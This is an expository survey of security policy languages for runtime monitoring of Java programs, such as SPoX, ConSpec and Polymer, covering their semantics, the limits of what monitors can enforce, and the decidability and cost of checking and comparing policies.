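SPoX (Security Policy XML) borrows from *aspect-oriented programming*, a technique for implementing features that affect many parts of a program. To log every file operation, for example, a programmer writes the logging code once, as *advice*, and adds a *pointcut*, a pattern that matches the operations where the advice should run. SPoX uses the pointcuts of AspectJ, an aspect-oriented extension of Java, without the advice.

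A pointcut can match method calls, field accesses, or individual bytecode instructions. It can also test arguments and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Names may contain wildcards, so one pattern can cover many methods that would each need a clause in ConSpec. The operator `cflow` matches when an unfinished call on the program's stack fits a given pattern. The program already keeps this stack, so the policy doesn't have to record those calls in its own state.

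AspectJ also lets a pointcut run an arbitrary Java condition, which might have side effects. *Cheko* (Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar, 2011) explains that SPoX replaces such conditions with a few fixed tests: whether an argument is null, how an integer compares with a constant, and whether a string matches a regular expression. Applying a string test to a non-string object requires calling its `toString` method, which may have side effects, so SPoX treats that call as a possible event.

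State variables hold integers and start at zero. A *global* variable has one value for the whole program, while an *instance* variable has a separate value for each object. The policy describes transitions as *edges*, each with a pointcut and one or more pairs of old and new values. The pair `3,4` for variable `s` means that the edge applies when `s` is 3 and changes it to 4. If an edge has several pairs, all the old values must match. An author can put an edge inside `forall` to repeat it for every integer in a range, which avoids writing a thousand edges for a limit of a thousand.

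The policy below, from Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar (2012), in *Aspect-Oriented Runtime Monitor Certification*, allows ten e-mails per run. It uses the shorter notation that they print in place of XML, with new comments:

```
(state name="s")              ; messages sent so far
(forall "i" from 0 to 9
  (edge name="count"          ; one more message
    (call "Mail.send")
    (nodes "s" i,i+1)))
(edge name="10emails"         ; the eleventh message
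  (call "Mail.send")
  (nodes "s" 10,#))
```

The symbol `#` marks a violation. Events that match no edge leave the state unchanged. In the 2008 core language, an event without an edge was a violation, as in SAL, although the longest example in that paper already used `#`. With the change, policy authors don't have to write edges for harmless events, but omissions are riskier. If the last edge were missing, the policy would count to ten and then allow unlimited e-mail, whereas the equivalent mistake in ConSpec, a missing guard, stops the program.

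To add the leak rule, an author needs a second variable:

```
(state name="r")              ; 1 after a private read
(edge name="read"
  (call "Files.readPrivate")
  (nodes "r" 0,1))
(edge name="leak"
  (call "Mail.send")
  (nodes "r" 1,#))
```

The edge `count` should then also contain the pair `(nodes "r" 0,0)`, which limits it to programs that have read nothing private. Otherwise a fourth message after a private read would match both `count` and `leak`. ConSpec settles such overlaps by the order of the guards, but SPoX edges have no order. Under the 2008 definition, an automaton accepts a run if at least one of its paths allows it, so `count` would let the leak through. Hamlen and Jones limited their rewriting procedure to deterministic policies, where the problem cannot arise.

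One of the group's later policies, in Jones and Hamlen's *Enforcing IRM Security Policies*, contains this overlap. It allows the file-sharing program XNap at most two more downloads than uploads. A `forall` running from −2,147,483,646 to 2 raises a counter at each download and lowers it at each upload, which defines about 4.3 billion edges in a few lines. When the counter is at 2, a further download matches both an edge from 2 to 3 and an edge from 2 to `#`. Jones and Hamlen intended the violation edge to take precedence, as it does in the monitor code that Hamlen and colleagues give for the ten-email policy. That code stores the new value in a temporary variable, halts the program if the violation edge applies, and updates the counter only after that check. The XNap policy is correct under that scheme, but a reader with only the 2008 definition would conclude that it allows the download.

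Jones and Hamlen also point out that SPoX state does not survive a restart, so a user could download two files, restart XNap and download two more. ConSpec's `Multisession` scope is meant for this case.

### What a SPoX policy means

Formally, a SPoX state assigns a number to every global variable and to every instance variable of every object. Each event is a *join point*, which describes the operation about to run, its arguments and the calls on the stack. The semantics translates the list of edges into a transition function over these states and events. A program satisfies the policy if the automaton accepts the event sequence of every possible execution.

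This definition doesn't specify how a monitor should check the rule, so the rewriter has to choose a method. The simplest method for a `forall` is a loop that tries every number in the range, which would be impractical for XNap. Hamlen and Jones observed that in most policies each pair depends on only one iteration variable, so two comparisons can replace the loop. For the ten-email policy, the inserted code only needs to test whether `s` is between 0 and 9.

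Leaving out the checking steps also lets policy authors write rules that no inlined monitor can enforce. One of Hamlen and Jones's example policies rejects any program that puts more than one value on Java's evaluation stack, the scratch space for calculations. Even adding two numbers takes two values, so any check the rewriter inserted would break the rule. Their prototype guards against this by making sure that none of its own code matches a pointcut in the policy.

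The response to a violation is also outside the policy. An author may give the rewriter extra code, for example to undo the program's last steps, but Hamlen and Jones treat this code as untrusted. If the code broke the policy, a separate verifier could reject the rewritten program.

### The prototype on real programs

The 2008 rewriter had about 4,000 lines of Java, not counting libraries. Hamlen and Jones tried it on RSSOwl, a news reader of about 5 megabytes, with a policy that forbids new outgoing network streams once the program has opened a file in the Windows directory. Rewriting took 17.6 seconds, about half of that on unpacking, repacking and other input and output. RSSOwl depends on user interaction, so they could not measure its speed formally, but they noticed no delay. When they made RSSOwl read a file covered by the policy and then contact the network, it stopped as intended.

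The two-state automaton in this policy is simple and correct, but its description of the events is incomplete. Hamlen and Jones acknowledge that the policy monitors only file constructors and that some library methods accept file names in other ways. The directory pattern also requires backslashes, but Java on Windows also accepts forward slashes, so a program could open `C:/WINDOWS/win.ini` undetected.

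Jones and Hamlen had similar trouble when they tried to keep the e-mail client Columba from accessing `.exe` files. Many Java methods can reach the file system, so they collected the ones they found in a reusable library of pointcuts, and they expected a closer search to find more. The policy also blocked a method for starting other programs, which disabled Columba's spell-checker. A restricted language makes the automaton easier to write correctly, but the policy writer still has to know which operations the policy should cover.

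Hamlen and Jones measured running time with SciMark, a set of five numerical benchmarks. They designed the policy as a worst case. It limited the total number of floating-point multiplications, so the program had to update a counter in its innermost loops, but the limit was too high to reach. Performance fell by 76 percent on average and by 50 to 80 percent on individual benchmarks. A 76 percent loss means a calculation takes a little over four times as long.

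That figure is a poor guide to the overhead of declarative policies, because a handwritten monitor that counted every multiplication would also be slow, and the prototype lacked many obvious optimizations. When the policy applied to method calls instead, the overhead was too small to measure. Hamlen and Jones describe the experiments as artificial and meant only to show that the approach is feasible.

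### Testing the labels

ConSpec and SPoX are hard to classify as imperative or declarative, and Hamlen's group has classified ConSpec in more than one way. The 2008 paper on SPoX describes ConSpec as a simplification of PSLang that keeps a restricted non-declarative part. Jones and Hamlen then listed ConSpec among languages that express policies purely declaratively. By 2012, Hamlen and colleagues were objecting that ConSpec's guard code, like advice, belongs to the trusted base.

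A ConSpec clause can be read as imperative or declarative. The assignment `sent = sent + 1` looks like an instruction to the monitor, but because guards have no side effects and updates always terminate, the clause is also a compact description of which state follows which. The SPoX pair `i,i+1`, repeated for *i* from 0 to 9, describes the same transitions as ConSpec's guard `sent < 10` with its assignment. A tool can translate either form into the other without relying on Java's semantics. It cannot do this for arbitrary PSLang updates, which may use loops to compute the new state.

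Whether a language is called imperative or declarative also doesn't determine whether its policies are finite-state. ConSpec's automata are all finite even though the language has assignments, while SPoX has no assignments but can express infinite automata. The difference comes entirely from instance variables. A SPoX policy with only global variables is finite-state, since every value comes from constants and every `forall` has fixed limits. But a rule that each file object may be read at most ten times needs a counter per object, and a program can create any number of objects. The 2008 prototype did not support instance variables, so every policy it could enforce was finite-state.

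ConSpec's `Object` scope brings it even closer to SPoX, because it also gives each object its own automaton. Those automata run separately, whereas a single SPoX edge can test and change the variables of two objects, such as a file and the file it is about to replace. Hamlen and Jones estimated that the two languages have essentially the same power, except that SPoX has richer patterns for events.

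Aktug and Naliuka, citing the 2004 report, criticized Polymer, like PSLang, for lacking a formal semantics. However, Bauer and colleagues had published a formal semantics for an idealized subset of Polymer in 2005, with a proof that the subset is type-safe. Type safety helps protect the monitor from the program it watches, but it does not show that a particular policy allows the right runs.

| Language | Form of statement | Computing power | Permitted responses | Formal semantics |
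|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | Declarative: a list of states and transitions | Finite-state, without variables | Halt | The text lists the automaton directly |
| PSLang | Imperative: code attached to events | Turing-complete | Report a violation or block the event | None from its designers |
| Polymer | Imperative: a Java class | Turing-complete | Allow, insert code, replace the result, throw an exception or halt | For an idealized subset |
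| ConSpec | Mixed: guards with assignments | Finite-state; one automaton per object under `Object` scope | Halt | Translation into an automaton |
| SPoX | Declarative: edges between variable values | Finite-state with global variables; possibly infinite with instance variables | None in the policy; the prototype halts | Translation into an automaton |

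## What it means for a policy language to be more expressive

People who call Polymer more expressive than ConSpec may mean that it can enforce policies ConSpec cannot, that its monitors can do more than halt the program, or that the same policy takes less work to write in it. A language can have one of these advantages without the others. For instance, SAL and ConSpec policies both denote finite automata and can only halt a program, but a policy that keeps a count is much shorter in ConSpec.

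### The policies a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. The exceptions include limits on waiting time and safety properties that no algorithm can check. For example, a policy might forbid a program to start any other program that would run forever. This is a safety property because each violation happens at a definite event and nothing later can undo it, but to enforce it exactly, the monitor would have to solve the halting problem.

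Schneider's definition did require the condition on each transition to be computable, but with infinitely many states this is not enough. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an automaton moves from state *n* to state *n* + 1 at every event. In state *n*, it allows a message only if program *n* eventually halts. In any single state, the condition is trivial to compute because it is either always true or always false. But no algorithm can determine which for every *n*, so no monitor can run this automaton.

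Ligatti credits Viswanathan, Kim and others with the correction, which is to require that an algorithm can decide whether a finite run is acceptable. His own version of the result starts from two demands on a monitor. It must be *sound*, meaning that only acceptable runs get past it, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves acceptable runs as they were. He proved that a halting monitor can meet both demands exactly when three conditions hold:

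- The policy is a safety property.
- The empty run, in which the program does nothing, is acceptable.
- Some algorithm decides, for every finite run, whether it is acceptable.

One half of the proof describes a monitor that works for every such policy. The monitor stores the whole run so far. When the next event arrives, it adds the event to the stored run, applies the decision algorithm to the extended run, and halts the program if the algorithm rejects it. The other half shows that any monitor that enforces a policy is itself a decision algorithm for that policy, because one can feed it a finite run and check whether the whole run gets through. The condition on the empty run excludes policies that forbid even doing nothing, since a monitor could not satisfy them by halting the program.

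A PSLang or Polymer author can write the monitor from this proof as a short program. Given unlimited memory and a complete set of events, a Turing-complete language can therefore enforce every computable safety property. It also lets the author write a check that never finishes, which leaves the monitored program waiting forever. SAL and ConSpec can enforce only a smaller class of policies, because a finite automaton can enforce a policy only if all possible histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent histories. SPoX can enforce policies outside this class when they use instance variables.

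Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider also required monitors to be computable, and compared monitoring with analyzing a program before it runs and with rewriting it. According to Ligatti's account, they showed that advance analysis can enforce only decidable properties of programs, such as halting within 100 steps on a particular input. A monitor can also ensure that a program never performs a certain action, which no advance analysis can decide for every program. Rewriting can enforce everything that monitoring can and more. The monitors in their model could read the program's full text, but firewalls and many other practical monitors receive only events. The policies an author can enforce therefore depend on the information the tool supplies as well as on the policy notation.

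### Monitors with limited memory

Policies also differ in what the monitor has to record. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that keep what Fong calls a *shallow history*, a record of which events have occurred but not in what order or how often.

The proof that such monitors are weaker uses four events. Suppose a policy allows only the runs *abcd* and *badc*, together with their beginnings. The monitor has stored the same set, {*a*, *b*}, after *ba* as after *ab*. Since it must allow *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*, it has to allow both events in both cases. It then also accepts *abdc*, which the policy forbids.

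Several established security policies need only a shallow history. The Chinese Wall policy depends on which files an analyst has seen, not the order in which they were seen. Another example, *one-out-of-k authorization*, sorts programs into types by what they do. A browser may open network connections, an editor may read the user's files, and both may use temporary files. Once a program has opened a connection, it no longer counts as an editor, so the monitor refuses it access to the user's files. Fong hoped that identifying such classes of policies would lead to special-purpose languages in which policy authors make fewer mistakes and tools can check policies efficiently.

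A shallow-history monitor can enforce the leak rule, because it only has to record whether a private read has occurred. It cannot enforce the limit of ten messages, at least if all messages count as the same event, because the set of past events is the same after one message as after nine. The number of states a policy needs therefore doesn't determine whether such a monitor can enforce it. The monitor can enforce a Chinese Wall policy for an unlimited number of companies, which needs infinitely many states, but not the message limit, which needs 11.

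Fong also warns that these comparisons depend on the choice of events. If every event carried its position in the run, a shallow-history monitor could recover the order of events from the set it stores and enforce any policy that a general security automaton can. A fair comparison of two languages therefore has to use the same events for both.

*Execution Monitoring Enforcement under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi, 2008) instead limits how much history a monitor may keep. Under such a limit, a monitor can enforce more policies if it can choose which events to keep. For example, it can enforce the leak rule by keeping a single private read. A monitor that always keeps only the last 100 events cannot enforce that rule, because a program could read a private file, do 100 harmless things and then send a message.

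### What a monitor gains by changing the run

The edit automata behind Polymer can do more than halt a program. At each step, an edit automaton checks its current state and the program's next event. It then either *inserts* an event of its own and checks the same program event again, or *suppresses* the program's event. To allow an event, it inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses everything from then on.

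One of Ligatti's examples is a cash machine whose software must write a log entry, dispense the money and then write a second entry for the same amount. This is not a safety property. A run that consists only of the first log entry is unacceptable, but the program can still put it right by completing the withdrawal. A halting monitor would have to let the first entry through and hope that the rest followed. Ligatti's Polymer policy holds events back until the sequence is complete:

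| The program calls | The policy's response | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| `logBegin(20)` | Hold the call back and report success | None |
| `dispense(20)` | Hold the call back and report success | None |
| `logEnd(20)` | Perform both held calls, then allow this one | Two log entries and 20 dollars |

If the program tries to dispense 100 dollars after announcing 20, the policy halts it before any money comes out.

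The printed code has an error. It sets `isInsert` while it performs the held calls, but its `query` method never reads it. Polymer also monitors calls that a policy makes, so the policy would treat its own `logBegin` as an illegal second announcement and halt the machine. The policy also assumes, as Ligatti says, that the held calls succeed. If the dispenser jams, the program has already received a report that the money was dispensed.

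A second example shows why a monitor may need to replace return values. Every file a program writes must eventually contain a copyright notice, but the program writes each file in several pieces and adds the notice last. If the monitor halts the program at the first piece, it stops a correct program. If the monitor lets that piece through, the program may quit before adding the notice. Ligatti's policy holds back all the writes until the file is complete.

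While the writes are held, the program may read the file or request its length or the time of its last change. Accurate results would show that none of the writes has happened, and the program might fail or start again. The policy therefore replaces the return values with those the held writes would have produced. The program continues normally, and no unfinished file reaches the disk.

Edit automata can enforce any computable policy that accepts the empty run and is what Ligatti calls a *renewal property*. A policy is a renewal property if an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are acceptable. The cash-machine policy qualifies because the run is acceptable after each complete withdrawal. Every safety property is also a renewal property. If all runs are finite, every policy is a renewal property, so an edit automaton can enforce any computable policy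 that accepts the empty run.

The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property when runs can be endless. With two resources, a program could open resource 1, open resource 2, close 1, reopen 1, close 2, reopen 2, and so on. It closes each resource eventually, but at least one is always open. A monitor that held back the program's actions until both resources were closed would wait forever.

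Holding back an event works only if the monitor can imitate its result. Ligatti's counterexample is a program that sends an e-mail and waits for the answer. The monitor cannot supply the answer itself, so it has to send the message before it can observe what the program does next. An AI agent's call to a search tool is similar, because the agent chooses its next step based on the results. Holding back can also fail when an event depends on when it happens, and a monitor may be unable to insert some events because it lacks a secret key.

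Extra responses can be useful even when they do not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Ligatti's e-mail policy labels spam by changing the subject line that the mail program receives, but he classifies the policy as a whole as a safety property. A halting monitor could only show the user the original subject or shut down the mail program.

Schneider argued similarly about notifying the program that an event is forbidden, as Polymer's Exception suggestion does. A monitor that can either notify or halt enforces the same policies as one that can only halt, but a monitor that always had to notify would enforce fewer. For example, suppose a program must release a resource within 100 steps. If it has not done so by then, an error message only lets it take another forbidden step.

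None of these responses requires a Turing-complete language. For the cash machine, the monitor has to store only the stage of the withdrawal and the amount, so a finite automaton is enough if the amount has an upper limit. ConSpec could have included clauses for holding events back or replacing results without including loops. Holding events back requires storage, and in general the number of held events can grow without limit. A monitor with a full buffer must not simply drop the oldest event, because the remaining events might then form a forbidden run.

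### Three policies that need more than a short list of states

In the single-recipient rule that caused trouble for SAL, the monitor has to remember only one name. A mail program might instead follow a rule that it may send only to addresses that have appeared in mail it received. Polymer or PSLang could express this with a set, shown here in pseudocode:

```
security state:
    set of strings seen = empty

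after the program receives a message:
    add every address in the message to seen

before the program sends a message:
    if the recipient is not in seen then halt
```

This is a shallow-history policy, since it depends only on which addresses have appeared. If the number of addresses is unlimited, an automaton for it needs infinitely many states. With 50 possible addresses, the smallest automaton has 2⁵⁰ states, one for each set of addresses the program might have seen. No two of these states can merge, because the policy's decision for at least one recipient differs between any two sets.

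The third policy requires a program that opens files and archives, which may be nested, to close whichever it opened last. A count is enough when there is only one kind of object, but here the monitor must store the order in which the program opened them. It can use a stack, adding an item at each opening and removing the top one at each closing.

Each policy has a finite automaton once an author sets a limit:

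| Policy | What the monitor stores | Limit | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every message to the same recipient | One name | Names of ten lowercase letters | 26¹⁰ + 1, about 141 trillion |
| Send only to addresses seen in received mail | A set of addresses | 50 addresses | 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 quadrillion |
| Close whichever file or archive was opened last | A stack | 100 open at once | 2¹⁰¹ − 1, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

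The second policy is easier to specify than the size of these automata suggests. Schneider recommends specifying a system's policy as a collection of simple automata. For the mail rule, this could be one automaton per address with two states, "not seen" and "seen", so 50 addresses would take 100 states in all. ConSpec can do much the same with 50 boolean variables, though the policy writer has to know the addresses in advance, which is rarely possible with mail. If the program represented each address as a single object, a SPoX instance variable could record whether that address had appeared, and the policy writer would need no list.

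Fong proved that a monitor that tracks only the current stack of unfinished calls and one that tracks only the set of past events (a shallow history) can each enforce policies that the other cannot. A shallow-history monitor cannot enforce a rule that forbids event *b* while a call to method *a* is unfinished. Once *a* has been called and has returned, a second call to *a* adds nothing to the set, so a monitor that allowed *b* between the calls must also allow it during the second one. A stack monitor cannot enforce a rule that forbids *b* forever after the first call to *a*, because when *a* returns, the stack is the same as if the call had never happened.

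SPoX avoids the first problem by making the call stack part of each event. A policy with a single state can use `cflow` to forbid network connections during a call to some method, however deeply the calls are nested. This illustrates Fong's point that richer events can replace memory in the monitor. The technique does not help with the files and archives, which a program may open in one method and close in another after the first has returned.

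A policy language could offer sets and stacks, like string variables, through a few fixed operations, such as adding an item or testing whether it is present, without allowing arbitrary code. A machine with a finite number of states and one stack is still much weaker than a general-purpose computer.

### The objection that every machine is finite

Every real machine is technically finite-state, so one might object that unlimited sets and stacks are irrelevant. Polymer's only advantage with respect to halting would then be that it makes policies easier to write.

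An equivalent finite automaton exists in principle, but it may be impossible to write out. With 300 possible addresses, the automaton for the mail rule needs 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The running monitor needs 300 bits because it stores only the current state.

Setting a limit can also change the policy. If the stack has room for 100 items and a program opens its 101st file, the monitor can halt the program, even though it has done nothing wrong. This is safe because, as Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original safety property. But the same reasoning would justify a monitor that forbids everything. The monitor can instead let the program continue without recording the new file, but then it can no longer check whether the program closes its files in the right order.

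When a monitor drops a record, the effect depends on the policy. If the mail monitor runs out of room and drops an old address, it becomes stricter, because the program can no longer send mail to that address. If a Chinese Wall monitor drops the record of a file that an analyst has read, it may let the analyst see a competitor's data. A policy author who limits the monitor's memory therefore has to decide what the monitor should do when it reaches the limit.

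ConSpec makes part of this decision visible by putting the largest integer and the maximum string length at the top of the policy. A Polymer policy that stores addresses in a Java table is also limited by the memory available to the Java virtual machine, but the policy does not have to state that limit. The policy's author may never have considered what the monitor will do when the table cannot grow.

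## What a machine can determine about a policy before it is used

If a policy is a finite automaton, a tool can check it for every possible run before any program runs under it, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone tries. After an edit, the tool can determine whether the program can still send messages at all, whether the policy ever forbids anything, and whether any two rules produce different decisions for the same event. It can also determine whether the old and new versions allow the same runs and, if not, whether the new one is stricter.

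Policy A is at least as strict as policy B if B allows every run that A allows, a relation called *language inclusion*. The two are *equivalent* if this holds in both directions. Two rules *conflict* if both apply to the same event in the same state and give different results, such as allow and deny. For security automata, a useful check is whether a particular event, such as sending a message, can ever happen. Checking whether the policy allows anything at all is of little use, because these automata always accept the empty run.

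### Searching a finite automaton

A tool can answer each question by following the transitions from the start state and marking every state it reaches. The table gives the approximate number of steps for deterministic automata with *n* and *m* states and *k* kinds of event.

| Question | What the tool looks for | Steps, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Can a message ever go out? | A reachable state with a transition for sending | *n* × *k* |
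| Does the policy ever forbid anything? | A reachable state with a missing transition | *n* × *k* |
| Is A at least as strict as B? | A reachable pair of states in which A can move and B cannot (if there is none, the answer is yes) | *n* × *m* × *k* |
| Are A and B equivalent? | A reachable pair in which only one can move (if there is none, the answer is yes) | *n* × *m* × *k* |
| Do two rules of a policy conflict? | A reachable state and an event for which two rules disagree | *n* × *k* × the number of pairs of rules |

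Suppose a tool compares the two-state leak rule with the 12-state policy that also limits the program to ten messages. It gives both automata the same events and records the pairs of states they reach. Only 12 of the 24 possible pairs are reachable, and in each of them the leak rule allows every event that the combined policy allows, so the combined policy is at least as strict. The tool also reaches a pair in which the program has already sent ten messages, where the leak rule allows another message and the combined policy does not. It can print this run of eleven sends as a counterexample to the claim that the leak rule is at least as strict as the combined policy.

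Comparing policies takes far more computation when an automaton can be in several states at once, as in Schneider's original definition. A tool may first have to convert an automaton with *n* states into a deterministic one with up to 2ⁿ, so thirty states could become more than a billion. *Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)* (Massacci and Siahaan, 2009) avoids this problem by considering only deterministic policies, on the grounds that a device's owner should have a clear idea of what to allow. The paper also describes *simulation*, a test in which one automaton must match the other's moves step by step. Simulation needs no conversion, but it can reject a policy that is in fact stricter. For deterministic policies, it gives the same answer as language inclusion.

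### Why no tool can do this for arbitrary code

All five questions are undecidable for policies in a Turing-complete language. The proof uses two policies that run one step of an arbitrary program P at each event. The *late ban*, which is the policy from the earlier example, forbids all messages once P has finished. The *late permit* forbids all messages until P finishes and then allows everything.

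- The late permit lets a message go out in some run exactly if P halts.
- The late ban forbids something exactly if P halts.
- The late ban is equivalent to a policy that allows everything exactly if P never halts.
- A policy that allows everything is at least as strict as the late ban exactly if P never halts.
- A rule that always allows messages conflicts with the late ban exactly if P halts.

A tool that could answer any one of these questions for every policy would therefore solve the halting problem. Aktug and colleagues say that PSLang's Java snippets make it undecidable whether one policy fits within another, and the late ban shows why.

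Each check in these two policies is quick because it runs only one step of P. Banning loops from policy code is therefore not enough to make the questions decidable, since the sequence of events can replace the loop. Two integers of unlimited size provide enough memory to simulate any program if the policy can increase them, decrease them and compare them with zero. ConSpec's limit on integer size is therefore as important as its ban on loops.

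A tool can still search for a run that the policy forbids by trying all runs of one event, then all runs of two events, and so on. If such a run exists and each of the policy's checks finishes, the tool will eventually find one. If the policy forbids nothing, the search never ends, because the acceptable runs tried so far cannot rule out a forbidden one later.

Some questions become undecidable well before a language is Turing-complete. The rule about closing nested files and archives in order is a policy with finitely many states and one stack. A tool can always determine whether such a policy ever forbids anything, but no algorithm can determine for every two such policies whether one is stricter than the other. Aktug and Naliuka cite the corresponding result for *context-free languages*, the sets of sequences that a finite-state machine with one stack can recognize, as a reason for restricting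 ConSpec.

### A chess game's contract

In ConSpec, language inclusion is the test of whether an application's contract fits the phone owner's policy. If the contract fits, and a signature or proof shows that the program obeys it, the program can run without a monitor.

Aktug and Naliuka give the example of an owner who allows each application five text messages a day. A weather application whose contract limits it to one message a day passes the comparison. An application that texts every contact on their birthday has no fixed daily maximum, so its contract does not match the policy. The phone can still install it with an inlined monitor that terminates it when it tries to send a sixth message in a day. The monitor slows the application somewhat and may interrupt it, but the policy is still fully enforced.

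Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2010), in *Provably correct inline monitoring for multithreaded Java-like programs*, work with a chess game for two players on separate phones. Each move takes either 20 bytes of network traffic or one text message, and the game ends after 100 moves at the latest. They conclude that one run needs at most 2,000 bytes and 100 text messages. Their ConSpec contract, with shorter method names and new comments, is:

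```
int bytesSent = 0;
int smsSent = 0;

BEFORE Socket.Send(byte[] array)      // network message
  array.Length == 20 && bytesSent + array.Length <= 2000 ->
                                      // no update yet
AFTER int sent = Socket.Send(byte[] array)
  true -> bytesSent += sent;          // add what was sent

BEFORE SmsMessage.Send()              // text message
  smsSent <= 100 ->
                                      // no update yet
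AFTER SmsMessage.Send()
  true -> smsSent += 1;
```

The device policy has the same two clauses for network traffic, except that it allows 10,000 bytes and does not restrict message size. It has no clause for text messages, so it ignores them.

Comparing the values of `bytesSent` in the two automata shows that the contract fits the policy. Both values start at zero and increase by the number that `Socket.Send` returns, so they are equal throughout every run. Whenever the contract allows a network message, `bytesSent` plus 20 is at most 2,000 and therefore also at most 10,000, so the policy allows the message too. The policy does not fit the contract, because it allows a first message of 21 bytes and the contract does not.

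The proof is short because both automata count the same thing. Suppose the device policy instead allowed at most 100 network messages. At 20 bytes per message, the contract guarantees this only if every call reports that it sent all 20 bytes. If some calls report fewer, `bytesSent` rises more slowly and the contract allows more than 100 messages. A tool would reject the match unless someone gave it a description of how `Socket.Send` behaves.

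The printed contract also allows 101 text messages, although Dam and colleagues write that it specifies at most 100. The guard `smsSent <= 100` tests the count before the `AFTER` clause raises it, so the 101st message passes with the count at 100. Changing `<=` to `<` would correct this. The clause for network traffic does not have this error because it adds the new message to the total before the comparison.

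The chess program never makes more than 100 moves, so the mistake would not lead to an extra message. It would make the phone's policy comparison fail when it should succeed, and the counterexample of 101 messages would lead the developer to the faulty guard. But if the device policy's author had written the same guard, the tool would report no problem, because it can compare the two policies only with each other, not with the limit their authors intended.

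These counts assume that each call returns before the next begins. If several threads send messages at the same time, they can all pass the guard before any call returns and raises the counter. Even with the corrected guard, the contract would not match a policy that counts each message in its `BEFORE` clause.

### Which constructs allow which checks

Aktug and Naliuka list the language constructs that each of their three techniques can handle. *Static analysis* here means checking a program's code against a policy before the program runs, and *matching* means comparing a contract with a policy.

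| Construct | Static analysis | Monitoring | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Object` and `Session` scopes | yes | yes | yes |
| `Multisession` and `Global` scopes | no | yes | yes |
| Booleans | yes | yes | yes |
| Bounded integers and strings | no | yes | yes |
| Object references | no | yes | no |
| Lists | no | yes | no |
| Unbounded integers, strings and lists | no | yes | no |
| Assignment | yes | yes | yes |
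| Local variables | no | yes | no |
| Conditional branches | no | yes | no |
| For-loops | no | yes | no |

Monitoring can handle every construct because the monitor only has to process the events of one run. Matching has to cover all runs, so it fails for unbounded values.

The last three rows are harder to explain. If all variables are bounded, the automaton stays finite even when an update contains a conditional branch or a loop that always ends. An author could rewrite a branch as two guards and replace a local variable with a longer expression. Matching would still be decidable in these cases, so the entries probably reflect what the project's matching method could process.

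Not every valid ConSpec policy is suitable for matching. ConSpec allows local variables in updates, but the table excludes them. Aktug and Naliuka also say that guards that look up object fields make matching undecidable. A policy author who wants a guarantee that matching will work has to use a subset of ConSpec.

### When a finite search takes too long

Even when a question is decidable, answering it may take far too long. Two integers that each range from 0 to 2,000 have 2,001 × 2,001 = 4,004,001 possible states, which a computer can check quickly. A third such integer raises the number to about 8 billion, and ten give about 10³³. Strings add states even faster. With ten-letter names, the single-recipient rule has 141 trillion states, and a tool that checked a million per second would need more than four years to check them all.

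The chess contract has 2,001 × 102 = 204,102 states if `Socket.Send` never reports more bytes than the program gave it. The device policy has 10,001 states, so there are about 2 billion pairs of states. Since `bytesSent` is always the same in both automata, at most 204,102 of these pairs are reachable, and a tool that ignored text messages would need only 2,001. Many practical comparisons are also much smaller than the worst case, but a tool cannot rely on this.

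*Symbolic* methods describe many states at once with a formula. They rely on a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the chess game, the tool can write *b* for the contract's `bytesSent`, *d* for the device policy's, and *l* for the length of the next message, and ask the solver for values that satisfy

*b* = *d*, *l* = 20, *b* + *l* ≤ 2,000 and *d* + *l* > 10,000.

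No such values exist, so the contract never allows a network message that the device policy forbids. The same query would work for limits in the billions.

The condition *b* = *d* is an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every event. Without it, the solver could choose *b* = 0 and *d* = 9,990, and the tool would report a violation that can never happen. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hard part. A tool for finite automata can instead check every state, but this may again take too long.

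A policy whose decisions don't depend on earlier events can be checked without an invariant. In *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, Hughes and Bultan translate rules in XACML, a standard language for access control, into formulas of true-or-false variables. To check whether one policy is at least as strict as another, their tool builds a formula whose solutions represent requests that the first policy allows and the second refuses. The first policy is at least as strict exactly when the formula has no solution.

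### Policies with infinitely many events

Massacci and Siahaan used solvers to handle the large number of possible events. In one of their examples, an application that has opened the phone's contact list may from then on connect only to addresses that begin with `https://`. This rule needs only two states and an error state, but an ordinary automaton would need a separate transition for every possible address. In *automata modulo theory*, each transition carries a formula, so one transition covers all `https://` addresses.

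To compare two policies, the method searches pairs of states as before. For each pair of transitions, it uses the solver to check whether one event could satisfy both formulas. Suppose a contract forbids all connections after the contact list has been opened, and the device policy allows only secure ones. The policy's error state is reachable only through an insecure connection, which the contract also forbids, so the contract matches the policy. If the contract allows secure connections and the policy allows none, any `https://` address satisfies both the contract's permission and the policy's ban, so the tool reports a violation.

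Massacci and Siahaan proved that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of pairs of states, if each call to the solver counts as one step. The time a call takes depends on the formulas. It grows only polynomially with the size of the formula for comparisons between function values, such as whether an address uses a given protocol, and for linear inequalities between fractions, which are enough for a rule about battery level. Linear inequalities between whole numbers are NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Massacci and Siahaan report that most of the policies in their requirements studies need only formulas that the solver can handle in polynomial time.

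Their formulas describe only the current call, so any information the policy needs about earlier calls still has to be part of the state. Counting therefore takes many states and transitions. A policy that allows at most 100 text messages has 102 states and 304 transitions. For the chess game's device policy, the automaton would need a state for each total from 0 to 10,000 and a transition wherever one message can change one total to another, about 50 million transitions.

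Massacci and Siahaan (2009), in *Inclusion Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*, tested a prototype on a desktop computer and on a phone with a 400 MHz processor and 64 megabytes of memory. For eight pairs of small policies, with two or three states each, the average time per pair was 2.4 to 4.7 seconds on the desktop and 3.8 to 4.3 seconds on the phone. Comparing a contract to send no text messages with a policy that allows at most 100 took 9.3 seconds on the desktop and 11.3 on the phone. The prototype visited 102 states to establish that the contract complies with the policy, which a person can see immediately.

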